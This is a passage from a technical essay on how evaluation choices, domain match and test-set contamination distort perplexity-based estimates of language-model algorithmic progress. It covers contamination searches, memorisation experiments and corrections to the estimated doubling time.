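7. **Report a second score at each model's best context length.** The gap between the two scores shows how much a model gains from reading more, and readers can decide whether to count it as progress.

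For many older models, only the published scores are available. An analyst can record the preprocessing, context length, stride and adaptation next to each score, entering "unknown" where necessary, and rerun the regression under different assumptions. For example, the analyst could lower all scores measured without overlap by 0.04 nats in one run and by 0.17 in another, which is the range in the two experiments above for windows of 1,024 tokens or more.

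## Choosing the test text and checking it against the training data

Two models scored in the same way may have trained on different data. One may have trained on text that closely resembles the test text, which is called domain match, and another on the test text itself, which is called contamination. Domain match and contamination both lower the loss, and neither can be detected from the scoring settings.

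### Training on the benchmark's own text

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained a model on the benchmark's own training set, so the training text was of the same kind as the test text. Since then, developers of large models have trained them mostly on web text and often tested them on the benchmarks without further training.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. It lists the best earlier result on each benchmark next to the score of the largest GPT-2, which was trained on 40 GB of web text (roughly nine billion tokens) but not on any of the benchmarks.

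| Benchmark | Size of its training set | Best earlier perplexity | GPT-2 | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million words | 46.54 | 35.76 | −0.26 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million words | 39.14 | 18.34 | −0.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million words | 18.3 | 17.48 | −0.05 |
| One Billion Word | about a billion words | 21.8 | 42.16 | +0.66 |

GPT-2 easily beat models trained on a benchmark's own training set when that set was small. On WikiText-103, it beat a model trained on Wikipedia by only 0.05 nats, despite training on about 90 times as much text. It did much worse than the best earlier model on the One Billion Word Benchmark, though the GPT-2 paper attributes this partly to the benchmark's shuffled sentences.

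The WikiText-103 result shows how domain match can distort an estimate of progress. The earlier record belonged to Transformer-XL, published weeks before GPT-2. The regression that Ho and colleagues fitted takes the size of a training set as an input, but not the kind of text in it. Based on this pair of models, it would estimate that six and a half doublings of data, plus a larger model, reduce loss by 0.05 nats. That lowers the data exponent, which makes progress look faster. But the web-trained models are also newer, and their poorer match to the benchmarks makes recent methods look worse and progress slower. The net effect depends on how the two kinds of model are spread over years and dataset sizes.

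Ho and colleagues also call the direction of the effect ambiguous. They expect it to be minor because they say most of their models were pretrained on larger datasets. That seems inconsistent with their own data, because more than half of the models are not transformers, and researchers typically trained those on the benchmark itself. Researchers also trained some early transformers this way, including Transformer-XL.

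### Wikipedia in the training data

Web-trained models also differ in whether their training data included Wikipedia. GPT-2's developers removed all Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them. Later developers usually left Wikipedia in, and many added it deliberately.

Ho and colleagues illustrate how this can affect a score with an experiment from *The Pile*. *The Pile* compares three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters and each trained on a 40 GB sample of a different corpus. The first corpus is the Pile itself, which combines English Wikipedia with 21 other sources, such as books, scientific papers and computer code. The other two come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One is a filtered version called CC-100, and the other is a raw version with only the non-English pages removed.

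| Training corpus | WikiText (perplexity per token) | Wikipedia part of the Pile (bits per byte) | Whole Pile (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 1.181 | 1.329 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 1.025 | 1.128 |

Perplexities of 8.27 and 5.59 per GPT-2 token differ by 0.39 nats per token, or about 0.43 nats per word at 1.10 subwords per word. At 0.1 nats a year, changing only the training text made as much difference as more than four years of algorithmic progress.

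Wikipedia alone can't explain the better result. It makes up 1.5% of the Pile by weight, and almost everything else in the two corpora differs as well, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge when they write of "Wikipedia and other high-quality data". Still, if the 40 GB sample kept the Pile's proportions, it included 0.6 GB of Wikipedia, about as much text as the whole WikiText-103 training set. The model would then have trained on something close to the benchmark's own training data, plus 39 GB of other text.

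CC-100 is also an odd baseline. Its makers scored web pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia and dropped those with very high or very low perplexity. According to *The Pile*, this discards text that is too similar to Wikipedia as well as text that is too different. Removing only Wikipedia from the Pile would isolate the effect of training on Wikipedia more cleanly.

The WikiText scores look too low. The largest GPT-2 scores 0.966 bits per byte on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, much better than the CC-100 model's 1.181. On WikiText, its perplexity of 17.48 per word corresponds to about 13.5 per token, much worse than the CC-100 model's 8.27. It is hard to see why the ranking would reverse so sharply between two samples of Wikipedia, so the WikiText evaluation probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't report. The 0.39 nats is therefore best read as a sign that the effect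 can be large.

Ho and colleagues expect the effect to appear in their data as a few models whose WikiText scores make them look worse than they are. These models, such as GPT-2, come from the years when developers had moved to web text but did not yet routinely include Wikipedia. When Wikipedia returns to the training data a year or two later, the regression counts the improvement in scores as better methods.

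### Whether rankings hold on other texts

The same table shows that the choice of test text can reverse a ranking. The model trained on CC-100 does better than the one trained on the raw crawl when tested on WikiText, but worse on the Pile as a whole and even on the Pile's Wikipedia articles. WikiText has only long articles that editors rated highly, while the Pile's Wikipedia articles average about one kilobyte, so rankings can differ even between two samples of Wikipedia.

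For *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, and three mixed web pages with sources such as books, papers and code. They removed the test text from all six corpora and scored the models on 546 domains, from Reddit forums to programming languages. The test text came from 16 sources, including WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank.

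The crawl-only models had higher perplexity overall, but the researchers warn that this partly reflects their choice of domains, most of which do not come from Common Crawl. The results for single domains are more informative. One crawl-only model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on another that covers much of the same material. The first collection is full of the typesetting language LaTeX, which the model had probably hardly seen because its makers filtered out such text. On some sources, the crawl-only models got worse as training went on. The gaps among the three models with mixed corpora were much steadier.

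A lower loss on one text does not guarantee a more capable model either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, and plots their scores on two language tasks against their loss. When loss was measured on web text, models from both corpora followed the same curve on a sentence-completion task. When it was measured on computer code, the curves separated, and C4 seemed much better. On a question-answering task, switching from web text to code reversed which corpus looked better.

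These reversals all involve a change of training data. When the data stays fixed, test texts mostly agree. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on different texts for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For models trained on the same corpus, the loss on text y follows from the loss on text x:

loss on y ≈ K × (loss on x − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

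Here Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on this corpus could reach on the two texts, and K and κ describe the shape of the curve. Models stayed on nearly the same curve when the researchers changed the model size, context length or optimiser settings, or replaced the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. Changing the tokenizer also made little difference once the researchers measured loss in bits per byte. But a new training corpus moved the models to a clearly different curve, and removing duplicates from the Pile moved them slightly.

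Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on this result. They assume that two models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, and they limit their method to research that improves the model without changing the training data. WikiText would suit such research because a new architecture that lowers the loss on WikiText should also lower it on other texts, whereas a new training corpus may lower it only on WikiText.

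In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training corpora from the same years to find out whether design or data had contributed more to progress. They decided against comparing the models by their loss on a fixed text, because it would have favored whichever corpus resembled it most. They used the average score on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead, and accepted noisier results. They estimated that data had improved efficiency 12-fold and model design 3.7-fold. Benchmarks can also favor some corpora, however. The makers of some recent corpora select pages by predicting which ones will improve a model's performance, and such pages may suit tests of this kind.

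Ho and colleagues' regression covers both better data and better use of data, but they say it cannot separate the two. Better data improves scores on their benchmarks only to the extent that it helps a model predict encyclopedia articles and 1980s business news. A corpus with more code and mathematics might produce a far more useful model without changing its WikiText score.

### Searching the training data for the test text

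Domain match is a matter of degree, and test texts other than WikiText can reveal it. Contamination calls for a search. The usual method looks for sequences of n consecutive words, called n-grams, that occur in both the test text and the training data:

1. Restore the test text to the form in which web pages carry it, with its rare words, numbers and normal punctuation.
2. Reduce both texts to lower-case letters and digits with single spaces, so that differences in formatting don't hide a match.
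3. Store every n-gram of the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can occasionally report a false match but never misses a true one.
4. Look up every n-gram of the test text and calculate the share that the filter contains.
5. Read a sample of the matches to separate stock phrases from copied passages.
6. Score the model again without the copied passages.

GPT-2's developers did this with sequences of eight words (8-grams) and a filter that gave at most one false match in 100 million. The table shows the share of each test set's 8-grams that they found in GPT-2's training data and in the benchmark's own training set.

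| Test set | In GPT-2's training data | In the benchmark's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| enwik8 | 6.31% | 7.50% |
| text8 | 3.94% | 2.34% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |
| Average | 3.2% | 5.9% |

The benchmarks' test sets had little overlap with GPT-2's training data, and on average less than with their own training sets. One of the 60 test articles in WikiText-103 also appears in its training set, and Wikipedia's editors reuse paragraphs across related articles, such as those on Korean War battles. The older models that trained on WikiText-103 therefore had some contamination too. Correcting only the newer models' scores would make progress look slower than it was.

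*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* also reports a score without the overlapping text for LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Leaving out every passage with any overlap raised GPT-2's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7, an increase of about 0.01 nats in its loss. Only about one passage in 200 had significant overlap.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, omits all four Wikipedia benchmarks that GPT-2's developers had used, because GPT-3's training data contained them entirely. It also omits the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large part of which was in the training data. It keeps only Penn Treebank, because that text predates the modern internet. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 20.50, compared with 35.76 for GPT-2. The text's age makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, since anyone can put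 an old text online.

Short n-grams match stock phrases, while long ones miss lightly edited passages. Paloma's procedure compares whole paragraphs instead. It ignores paragraphs shorter than 13 words or symbols and removes the whole training document if any other paragraph in it matches the test text. Magnusson and colleagues did not apply it to code, which consists of short lines that often recur. Exact matching of either kind misses paraphrases and translations.

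Searching the training data with a standard benchmark file can miss overlap, because the file replaces some words with an unknown-word symbol and sequences containing that symbol can't match the original text. In Penn Treebank, the symbol replaces 4.8% of words. If the symbols are evenly spread, they appear in about a third of 8-word sequences and nearly half of 13-word sequences. Penn Treebank also replaces each number with the letter N, which rules out more matches. GPT-2's overlap of 0.88% on Penn Treebank may therefore be too low if its developers searched with the standard file. In WikiText-103, symbols replace only 0.4% of words, and the loss of matches is about 3%.

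The most common obstacle is that developers rarely publish their training data. Outsiders then have only the model to work with.

### Testing the model for memorisation

One test is to give a model the beginning of a test article and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Another is to compare its loss on the test text with its loss on similar text that it can't have seen.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how sensitive these tests are, using pairs of models with one billion or eight billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary data, and the other on the same data with extra passages inserted at random, each between 1 and 256 times. Some passages came from Wikipedia articles about events after the date of the main corpus, so they were unlikely to appear elsewhere in the training data. For the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens,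 four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower its loss measurably, but word-for-word recall began to show a difference only at 16 copies. Training on an article may therefore improve a model's predictions of it even when the model can't reproduce it word for word.

The comparison of losses is more sensitive, but it needs a fair reference text, because a passage can have a low loss either because the model memorised it or because it is easy to predict. Wei and colleagues could distinguish the two causes because they had chosen at random which passages to insert, and nobody has done that for WikiText. Other highly rated Wikipedia articles are the obvious choice of reference text, but a model that trained on WikiText's test articles has probably trained on those too.

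Contamination can also change a model's perplexity on the clean text used for comparison. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compares language models trained from scratch with and without 82 books that contain sentences from a speech-recognition test. The models trained on the books assigned higher probability to the leaked sentences, and lower probability to sentences that had not leaked, than the models trained without them. The gap between one model's perplexity on leaked and clean text therefore overstates how much contamination lowered its perplexity on the leaked text.

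### Using text written after the training cutoff

If all the test text is newer than a model's training data, the model can't have memorised it. Using newer text is the most reliable of the three methods for comparing current models. Developers of new models can also apply this method to private text.

New text is less useful for measuring progress over a decade. Older models have no published scores on it, so an analyst needs their weights, which are hard to find for most models from before 2018. New text also puts older models at a disadvantage. An article from 2026 contains many names and events that appear in the training data of a 2025 model but not a 2019 model, so part of the newer model's lead comes from fresher data. Scoring each model on text from just after its own training cutoff avoids this, but then the texts differ, and some years' articles may be easier to predict than others'.

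New text can also contain old text, such as quotations and reused paragraphs. Wei and colleagues chose articles newer than their corpus, but they still searched the corpus for everything they planned to insert and removed 7,540 documents that matched. Each test text is also useful only for a short time, because the next generation of models may train on it.

### How much contamination lowers perplexity

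The effect on the average loss depends on two quantities, the share of the test tokens that the model has memorised and how far the loss on them falls:

fall in average loss = share × (loss without contamination − loss on the memorised tokens)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.8 nats on text it has not seen, but has memorised 5% of the test tokens, on which its loss is only 0.1 nats. Its average loss is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 2.8 = 2.665 nats. Memorisation has lowered the loss by 0.135 nats and the perplexity from 16.4 to 14.4, or by about 13%. That equals 16 months of progress at 0.1 nats a year.

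The table shows the fall in average loss, in nats, for other shares and for weaker memorisation.

| Share of test tokens seen in training | Loss on them 0.1 (memorised) | Loss on them 1.4 (half memorised) | Loss on them 2.5 (slightly familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.135 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 2.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |

GPT-2's training data had a 2.4% overlap with WikiText-103, which probably lowered its loss by less than 0.1 nats, since many of the matches were common phrases that any model predicts well. The last row matters most for later models. If the training data contains every test article, partial memorization of all of them lowers the loss by 0.30 nats, even if the model can't reproduce any of them word for word. That is a larger reduction than from perfect recall of a tenth of the text.

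Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested how much a model's loss on a text falls when its training data contains copies of that text. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve of loss on the solutions against training compute and used it to estimate the loss with unlimited compute. With no copies, this estimate was 3.594 nats, and almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, the estimate was 0.035 nats.

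The share of problems the models solved hardly changed with up to ten copies in the training data but jumped at about a hundred. Contamination therefore affects perplexity at far fewer copies than it affects accuracy, so estimates of progress based on perplexity are more vulnerable to it.

The figures do not carry over to WikiText and large models, for three reasons. The limit of 3.594 nats is an extrapolation from five small models. One copy of MATH, at 1.4 million tokens, was also a large addition to the training data, making up 0.2% of the smallest model's and 0.02% of the largest's. And MATH uses mathematical notation that is scarce in ordinary web text, so part of the apparent contamination effect probably came from the models learning the style, not the answers. Consistent with this, further training on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss for models that had seen few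 or no copies of the test.

Wei and colleagues tested models closer to current ones and found that the same number of copies of a passage led to weaker memorization in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Memorization of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training was gone by the end, while passages that appeared in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than those spread throughout training.

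If only a text's share of the training data mattered, the four copies that lowered the loss in the Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens would correspond to 600 copies in the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Many sites copy Wikipedia, and developers often repeat it in training data (the Pile includes it three times), but 600 copies of an ordinary article seems like a lot. However, the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones, and the largest Llama models are far larger than both. These experiments don't show how much of Llama 3.1 70B's low perplexity on WikiText-2 (2.8) is due to training on the test articles.

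### Why contamination follows data size as well as date

Contamination depends on how much text a developer collects as well as on when the model was trained. If it depended only on time, with newer models more contaminated, the regression would count it as algorithmic progress and overestimate the rate. GPT-2's developers selected 40 GB of pages and could leave out Wikipedia. A year later, GPT-3's developers collected far more, and their training data contained four benchmarks in full. A larger crawl is more likely to include a given article and the sites that copied it. Developers also tend to train larger models on larger datasets, and larger models memorise text after seeing fewer copies of it.

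To the extent that contamination helps models trained on more data, the regression overestimates the value of data and underestimates the rate of progress. Contamination makes progress look faster only to the extent that it is greater in newer models than in older ones trained on the same amount of data.

However, training on more fresh text can dilute contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their contaminated models for longer on fresh text, the loss on the test set rose because copies of it made up a smaller share of the data. This happened with about 32 or more copies for models with 34 million parameters, and with one or more for models with 93 million. A regression on these models' scores would therefore underestimate the value of data and overestimate progress. Whether contamination grows or shrinks with dataset size depends on whether the extra text includes more copies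 of the test set. A wider crawl usually adds copies, while adding books or code to the same crawl usually doesn't.

Penn Treebank offers a partial check, because its articles are less common online than Wikipedia's. If contamination caused much of the measured trend, the loss of large web-trained models should have fallen faster on WikiText than on Penn Treebank. An analyst can record whether each model's training data included the benchmark's training set, Wikipedia or the test articles, and whether the developer removed overlapping text, then fit the trend on each benchmark separately and compare the rates. A faster fall on WikiText could also come from domain match, since adding Wikipedia to the training data helps on WikiText but hardly on Penn Treebank. If the two rates agree, neither contamination nor domain match can explain much of the trend, unless Penn Treebank has also leaked into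 the training data.

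## Calculating how far the estimated rate moves

Several of the differences in scoring and training data are equivalent to a year or more of apparent progress for a single model. Their effect on the estimated doubling time is harder to judge, because it depends on how many models each difference affected, when it appeared, and whether the regression attributes it to time or to something else.

### The procedure

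1. **Express the effect in nats.** A fraction p cut from the perplexity lowers the loss by −ln(1 − p), so a 30% cut is 0.357 nats. Effects in nats can be added, but percentages can't, since two successive cuts of 30% make a cut of 51%.
2. **Date it.** Record for each model whether the effect applies, does not apply or is unknown. The publication year is not enough, because word-level and subword models appeared side by side for several years.
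3. **Work out what the other variables absorb.** The year terms pick up only what still changes with date among models of equal size, with equal data, on the same benchmark.
4. **Correct the scores and refit.** Unit errors multiply the loss, while most other effects add to it. Fit the old and the corrected scores to the same random resamples of the models. Otherwise sampling noise of several months can hide the difference between the two results.
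5. **If refitting is impossible, bound the change by hand.**

The hand calculation is short. The doubling time is proportional to the exponent divided by the year term. If a share s of the yearly fall in loss is measurement drift, and the exponent is right, then

corrected doubling time = estimated doubling time / (1 − s)

A share of 25% raises the estimate from 8.4 months to 11.2. If the drift hides progress, the share s is negative, and a share of −25% lowers the estimate from 8.4 months to 6.7.

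When the error also grows with the amount of data, both halves of the ratio need correcting. With c_D and c_Y for the error per doubling of data and per year,

corrected doubling time in months = 12 × (gain per doubling + c_D) / (gain per year + c_Y)

A 10% yearly fall in perplexity is a gain of 0.105 nats a year. If data is the only input, a doubling time of 8.4 months implies a gain of 0.074 nats per doubling of data. The corrected doubling time is 9.3 months if scores become 0.01 nats too low with each year, and 7.3 months if they become 0.01 nats too low with each doubling of data.

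Many scoring practices changed once instead of drifting steadily. A least-squares line through a one-time drop still slopes downward. If the models are spread evenly over T years, and a drop of h nats comes after a fraction f of that time, the line falls by

6 × f × (1 − f) × h / T nats per year

A drop halfway through has the largest effect, 1.5 × h / T. A drop a tenth of the way from either end has about a third of that effect.

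### Two bounds

Neither of the following bounds appears in Ho and colleagues' paper, but both can be calculated from their figures.

The first calculation treats longer context as drift. Ho and colleagues estimate that growing context lengths lower the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does. Removing that entire effect raises the 8.4-month estimate to between 9.3 and 21 months, and the revised 6.1-month estimate to between 6.8 and 15.3 months.

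The upper end is probably far too high. The formula applies the same share to every year, but recurrent networks could already draw on the whole text, so longer windows mattered mainly from about 2018. In an experiment by Press, Smith and Lewis on WikiText-103, lengthening the window from 256 to 1,024 tokens lowered the loss by 0.05 nats with full overlap and by 0.12 without it. Treating this drop as a one-time change halfway through the period gives a corrected doubling time of 9.0 to 9.9 months. Even this correction is appropriate only for comparing models that read the same amount of text.

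The other bound concerns the switch from words to subwords, which Ho and colleagues say can cut perplexity by about 30%, citing Wang and colleagues. A 30% cut is a drop of 0.357 nats. If it came halfway through the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, it would add 1.5 × 0.357 / 11 = 0.049 nats a year to the fitted slope. That is 46% of the estimated 0.105, so the corrected doubling time would be 15.6 months, or 11.3 months if the uncorrected doubling time is 6.1 months.

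This bound rests on strong assumptions:

- **Every later model switched.** Ho and colleagues found that most models on each benchmark use about the same vocabulary, so this is certainly false. If a quarter of the later models switched, the corrected figure is 9.5 months.
- **The whole drop is a change of unit.** Any real benefit from subwords belongs in the rate of progress. Real benefits may be small, though. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that inefficient tokenization can raise training cost by 68%. A blog post revised in February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects that this figure seems to come from using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, and that the usual subword tokenizers perform about equally well.
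- **Nothing else absorbs it.** Suppose the switch depended on dataset size instead of date, and dataset sizes were spread evenly over 18 doublings, from one million tokens to about 260 billion. The drop would then inflate the gain per doubling by 0.030 nats, and the corrected doubling time would be 5.0 months.
- **The models are spread evenly over the period.** Ho and colleagues have few models from before 2017. If nearly all the models fell within seven years, with the switch in the middle, the drop would add 0.076 nats a year and the corrected figure would be about 31 months.

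The same 30% drop can therefore mean that the true doubling time is much longer or much shorter than 8.4 months. An analyst who knows the size of an error but not which models have it can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

### All the effects by size, timing and direction

The table lists the differences discussed so far. The last column corrects the estimated doubling time of 8.4 months for each difference, assuming that the difference arose halfway through the period, affected every later model and no earlier one, and was not absorbed by other variables. The row for longer context uses the yearly shares above instead. These are outer limits, since no difference affected every later model.

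| Difference in newer scores | Size (nats) | When it appeared | Effect on apparent progress | Corrected doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per subword taken as loss per word | 0.22 to 0.37 | About 2019 | Exaggerates | 11.7 to 16.1 |
| Wikipedia in the training data | Up to 0.43 | About 2020 | Exaggerates | Up to 18.9 |
| Test text in the training data | 0.03 to 0.30 | About 2020 | Exaggerates if it follows date, hides if it follows data size | 8.7 to 13.7 if it follows date |
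| Longer context | 0.01 to 0.06 a year | Mostly from 2018 | Exaggerates, if it counts as drift | 9.3 to 21 |
| Rare words restored, Penn Treebank | About 0.38 | About 2019 | Hides | 5.6 |
| Rare words restored, WikiText-103 | About 0.03 | About 2019 | Hides | 8.1 |
| Spacing and other artefacts left in | 0.06 to 0.25 | About 2019 | Hides | 6.3 to 7.8 |
| Wide strides or no overlap | 0.04 to 0.17 | About 2018 | Hides | 6.9 to 8.0 |
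| No adaptation to the test text | 0.01 to 0.10 | Late 2010s | Hides | 7.4 to 8.3 |
| Only one tokenization counted | 0.02 to 0.06 | About 2019 | Hides | 7.8 to 8.2 |
| No training on the benchmark's own text | Not isolated | About 2019 | Probably hides | Not calculated |

The sizes come from single experiments or, for test text in the training data, from invented examples. They don't settle whether the net effect exaggerates or hides progress, because the upper values of the one-time differences that exaggerate it add up to 1.1 nats and those that hide it add up to almost 1.0. The net effect depends on how many models each difference affected.

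For the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ho and colleagues sorted their models by whether the training data included the benchmark's training set, its test set, both or neither. About 85% of the models had trained on the training set but not the test set, about 13% on both, and about 2% on neither. Lack of training on the benchmark's own text can therefore have affected only about five of the 231 models. However, one of those five is presumably GPT-2, and a few large models can influence the fitted exponents a good deal.

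If the 13% of models with test text in their training data all date from the second half of the period, they make up about a quarter of the later models. If their scores are 0.30 nats too low, correcting them would lengthen the estimated doubling time from 8.4 months to about 9.3. But when Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to only the 85% classed as free of test text, the doubling time fell from 6.1 to 5.7 months. We would expect a small fall if contamination mostly accompanies larger datasets, but this one is well within the noise. Classifying the models must have involved some guesswork, since developers rarely publish their training data.

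Errors in one model's score can offset each other. Suppose a transformer's loss is 0.25 nats too low because it is per subword, 0.13 too high because the evaluator left WikiText's odd spacing in place, and 0.10 too high because the windows did not overlap. The score is then only 0.02 nats too low, but if an analyst corrects only the unit, it becomes 0.23 nats too high. Similarly, across the whole dataset, if papers report their tokenizers more often than their strides, correcting only what they report could replace a small bias with a larger one in the opposite direction.

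### The defence from the size of the trend

Ho and colleagues argue that a trend of around 10% a year is too large to be drift in scoring practice, because average practice is unlikely to change that much from one year to the next.

There is a strong argument against drift as the whole explanation. Over 11 years, a fall of 10% a year compounds to a 3.2-fold reduction in perplexity among models with equal parameters and data. To produce that without any progress, researchers would have had to adopt a new practice every year that lowered log perplexity by 0.105 nats, and apply it to all their models. Nearly all of these practices would also have had to favour newer models, but more than half of the rows in the table favour older ones.

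The estimate also changed little when Ho and colleagues varied the analysis. The table shows results from the NeurIPS version.

| Variation | Median doubling time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Added term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Added irreducible loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Only models trained on the training set but not the test set | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |
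| Allowance for correlated errors within papers | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |

None of these variations gives a clearly longer doubling time, as at least one might if drift made progress look much too fast. But all of them use the published scores unchanged. Only the vocabulary term tries to account for a scoring difference, and it measures the unit poorly. Corrections to the underlying records had a larger effect than any of these variations, lowering the doubling time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. Drift with a share of −38% would have changed the estimate by as much.

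The defence is weaker against the claim that the rate is wrong by a third or a half. It compares a year's progress with a year's change in practice, but a single lasting change in practice lowers every later score. That change adds to the slope over the whole period, even if practice stays the same in most years. The table shows how much drift would move the doubling time from 8.4 months to a given value.

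| True doubling time | Drift as a share of the trend | Steady drift, total over 11 years | One-time change halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 16% | 0.19 nats | 0.12 nats |
| 12 months | 30% | 0.35 nats | 0.23 nats |
| 14.3 months (upper end of the 95% interval) | 41% | 0.48 nats | 0.32 nats |
| 16.8 months | 50% | 0.58 nats | 0.39 nats |
| No progress | 100% | 1.16 nats | 0.77 nats |

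Raising the average later score by 0.23 nats is enough to lengthen the estimated doubling time to a year. That is about the gap between the largest Megatron-LM's loss per word and its loss per subword. If only a third of later models are affected, each of their scores has to be 0.7 nats too low to shift the average that much, which is more than any difference in the list of effects. A net shift large enough to double the estimated doubling time therefore looks unlikely, but a change of 10% to 20% in either direction would not be surprising.

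The published interval shows how much the result varies when the models are resampled. Resampling keeps any bias the models share, so the interval does not cover this risk. A drift share of 30% would move the whole interval from 4.5–14.3 months to 6.4–20.4 months.

Some of Ho and colleagues' other results bear on whether such a shift occurred around 2018 or 2019. One variant of their equation multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by the same factor, and the fitted factor lowers the loss by 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. A unit error has the same form and lowers the loss by about 9% at 1.10 subwords per word. So even if transformers were no better than recurrent networks, the fit would suggest that at most about 60% of transformer scores have this error. Since transformers are better, the true share is probably much lower. This limit is rough because wide strides raise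 transformers' scores and could hide part of a unit error.

Errors within papers give another rough limit on differences in scoring between papers. Models from the same paper tend to miss the fitted curve in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.45. Given a typical error of 0.22 nats, the shared part is typically about 0.15 nats. Similar methods within a paper must explain some of that, so differences in scoring between papers of the same period are probably smaller. This limit does not apply to drift that follows the publication date, because the year terms would already have absorbed it.

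A fit to models from one side of the switch would avoid most of the problem. Ho and colleagues tried leaving out all transformers. In the March 2024 version, this gave a median of 8.8 months, very close to the main estimate, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the agreement is weak evidence. They also compared later models directly with Megatron-LM and with ALiBi, a transformer from 2021. In the NeurIPS version, the compute needed to match them halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months, respectively. We would expect these slower rates if a one-time shift around 2018 had inflated the main estimate. But each comparison uses only a handful of models, and the same method gave 5.9 months for GPT-2 in the March version.

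### Experiments that use one measurement

Researchers can rule out drift by training old and new methods today and scoring them the same way. Gundlach and colleagues did this for model design. They trained an LSTM, an early-style transformer and a modern transformer on the same web corpus, C4, with GPT-2's tokenizer, sequences of 128 tokens and the same validation procedure. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. Differences in tokenizer, test text or training data therefore can't explain their results.

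The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. (The paper gives these targets as 3.4 and 2.5, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9.) The early-style transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the growing advantage over the LSTM came mostly from the switch to transformers rather than from later refinements.

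Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute that the trend among notable models implies for 2023. They estimate a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 from smaller innovations, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

They compare this factor of 3,360 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 and find a gap of 6.5 times. But their figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023. At one doubling every eight months, 11 years would give about 93,000, so the gap is closer to 28 times. Doubling times are easier to compare, and a factor of 3,360 in 11 years is one doubling every 11.3 months rather than every eight.

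Patel and Han compared model designs and corpora from 2019 to 2025 by training models with up to 10¹⁹ operations of compute and scoring them all on the same ten benchmarks. The designs range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filters for quality. The 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from model design were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total gain of 44-fold in six years, or one doubling every 13.2 months. Their scores are not perplexities, so differences in units or stride do not affect them.

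| Comparison | Efficiency gain | Years | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, innovations tested at small scale | 7.9 | 11 | 44 |
| The same, with literature estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models | 76 | 11 | 21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 3,360 | 11 | 11.3 |
| Patel and Han, better models only | 3.7 | 6 | 38 |
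| Patel and Han, better data only | 12.0 | 6 | 20 |
| Patel and Han, both | 44 | 6 | 13.2 |

(Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute.)

A third comparison gives a similar figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a small training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post attributes roughly a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 100 corresponds to one doubling every 12.6 months, though it includes faster software that saves money without reducing the number of operations.

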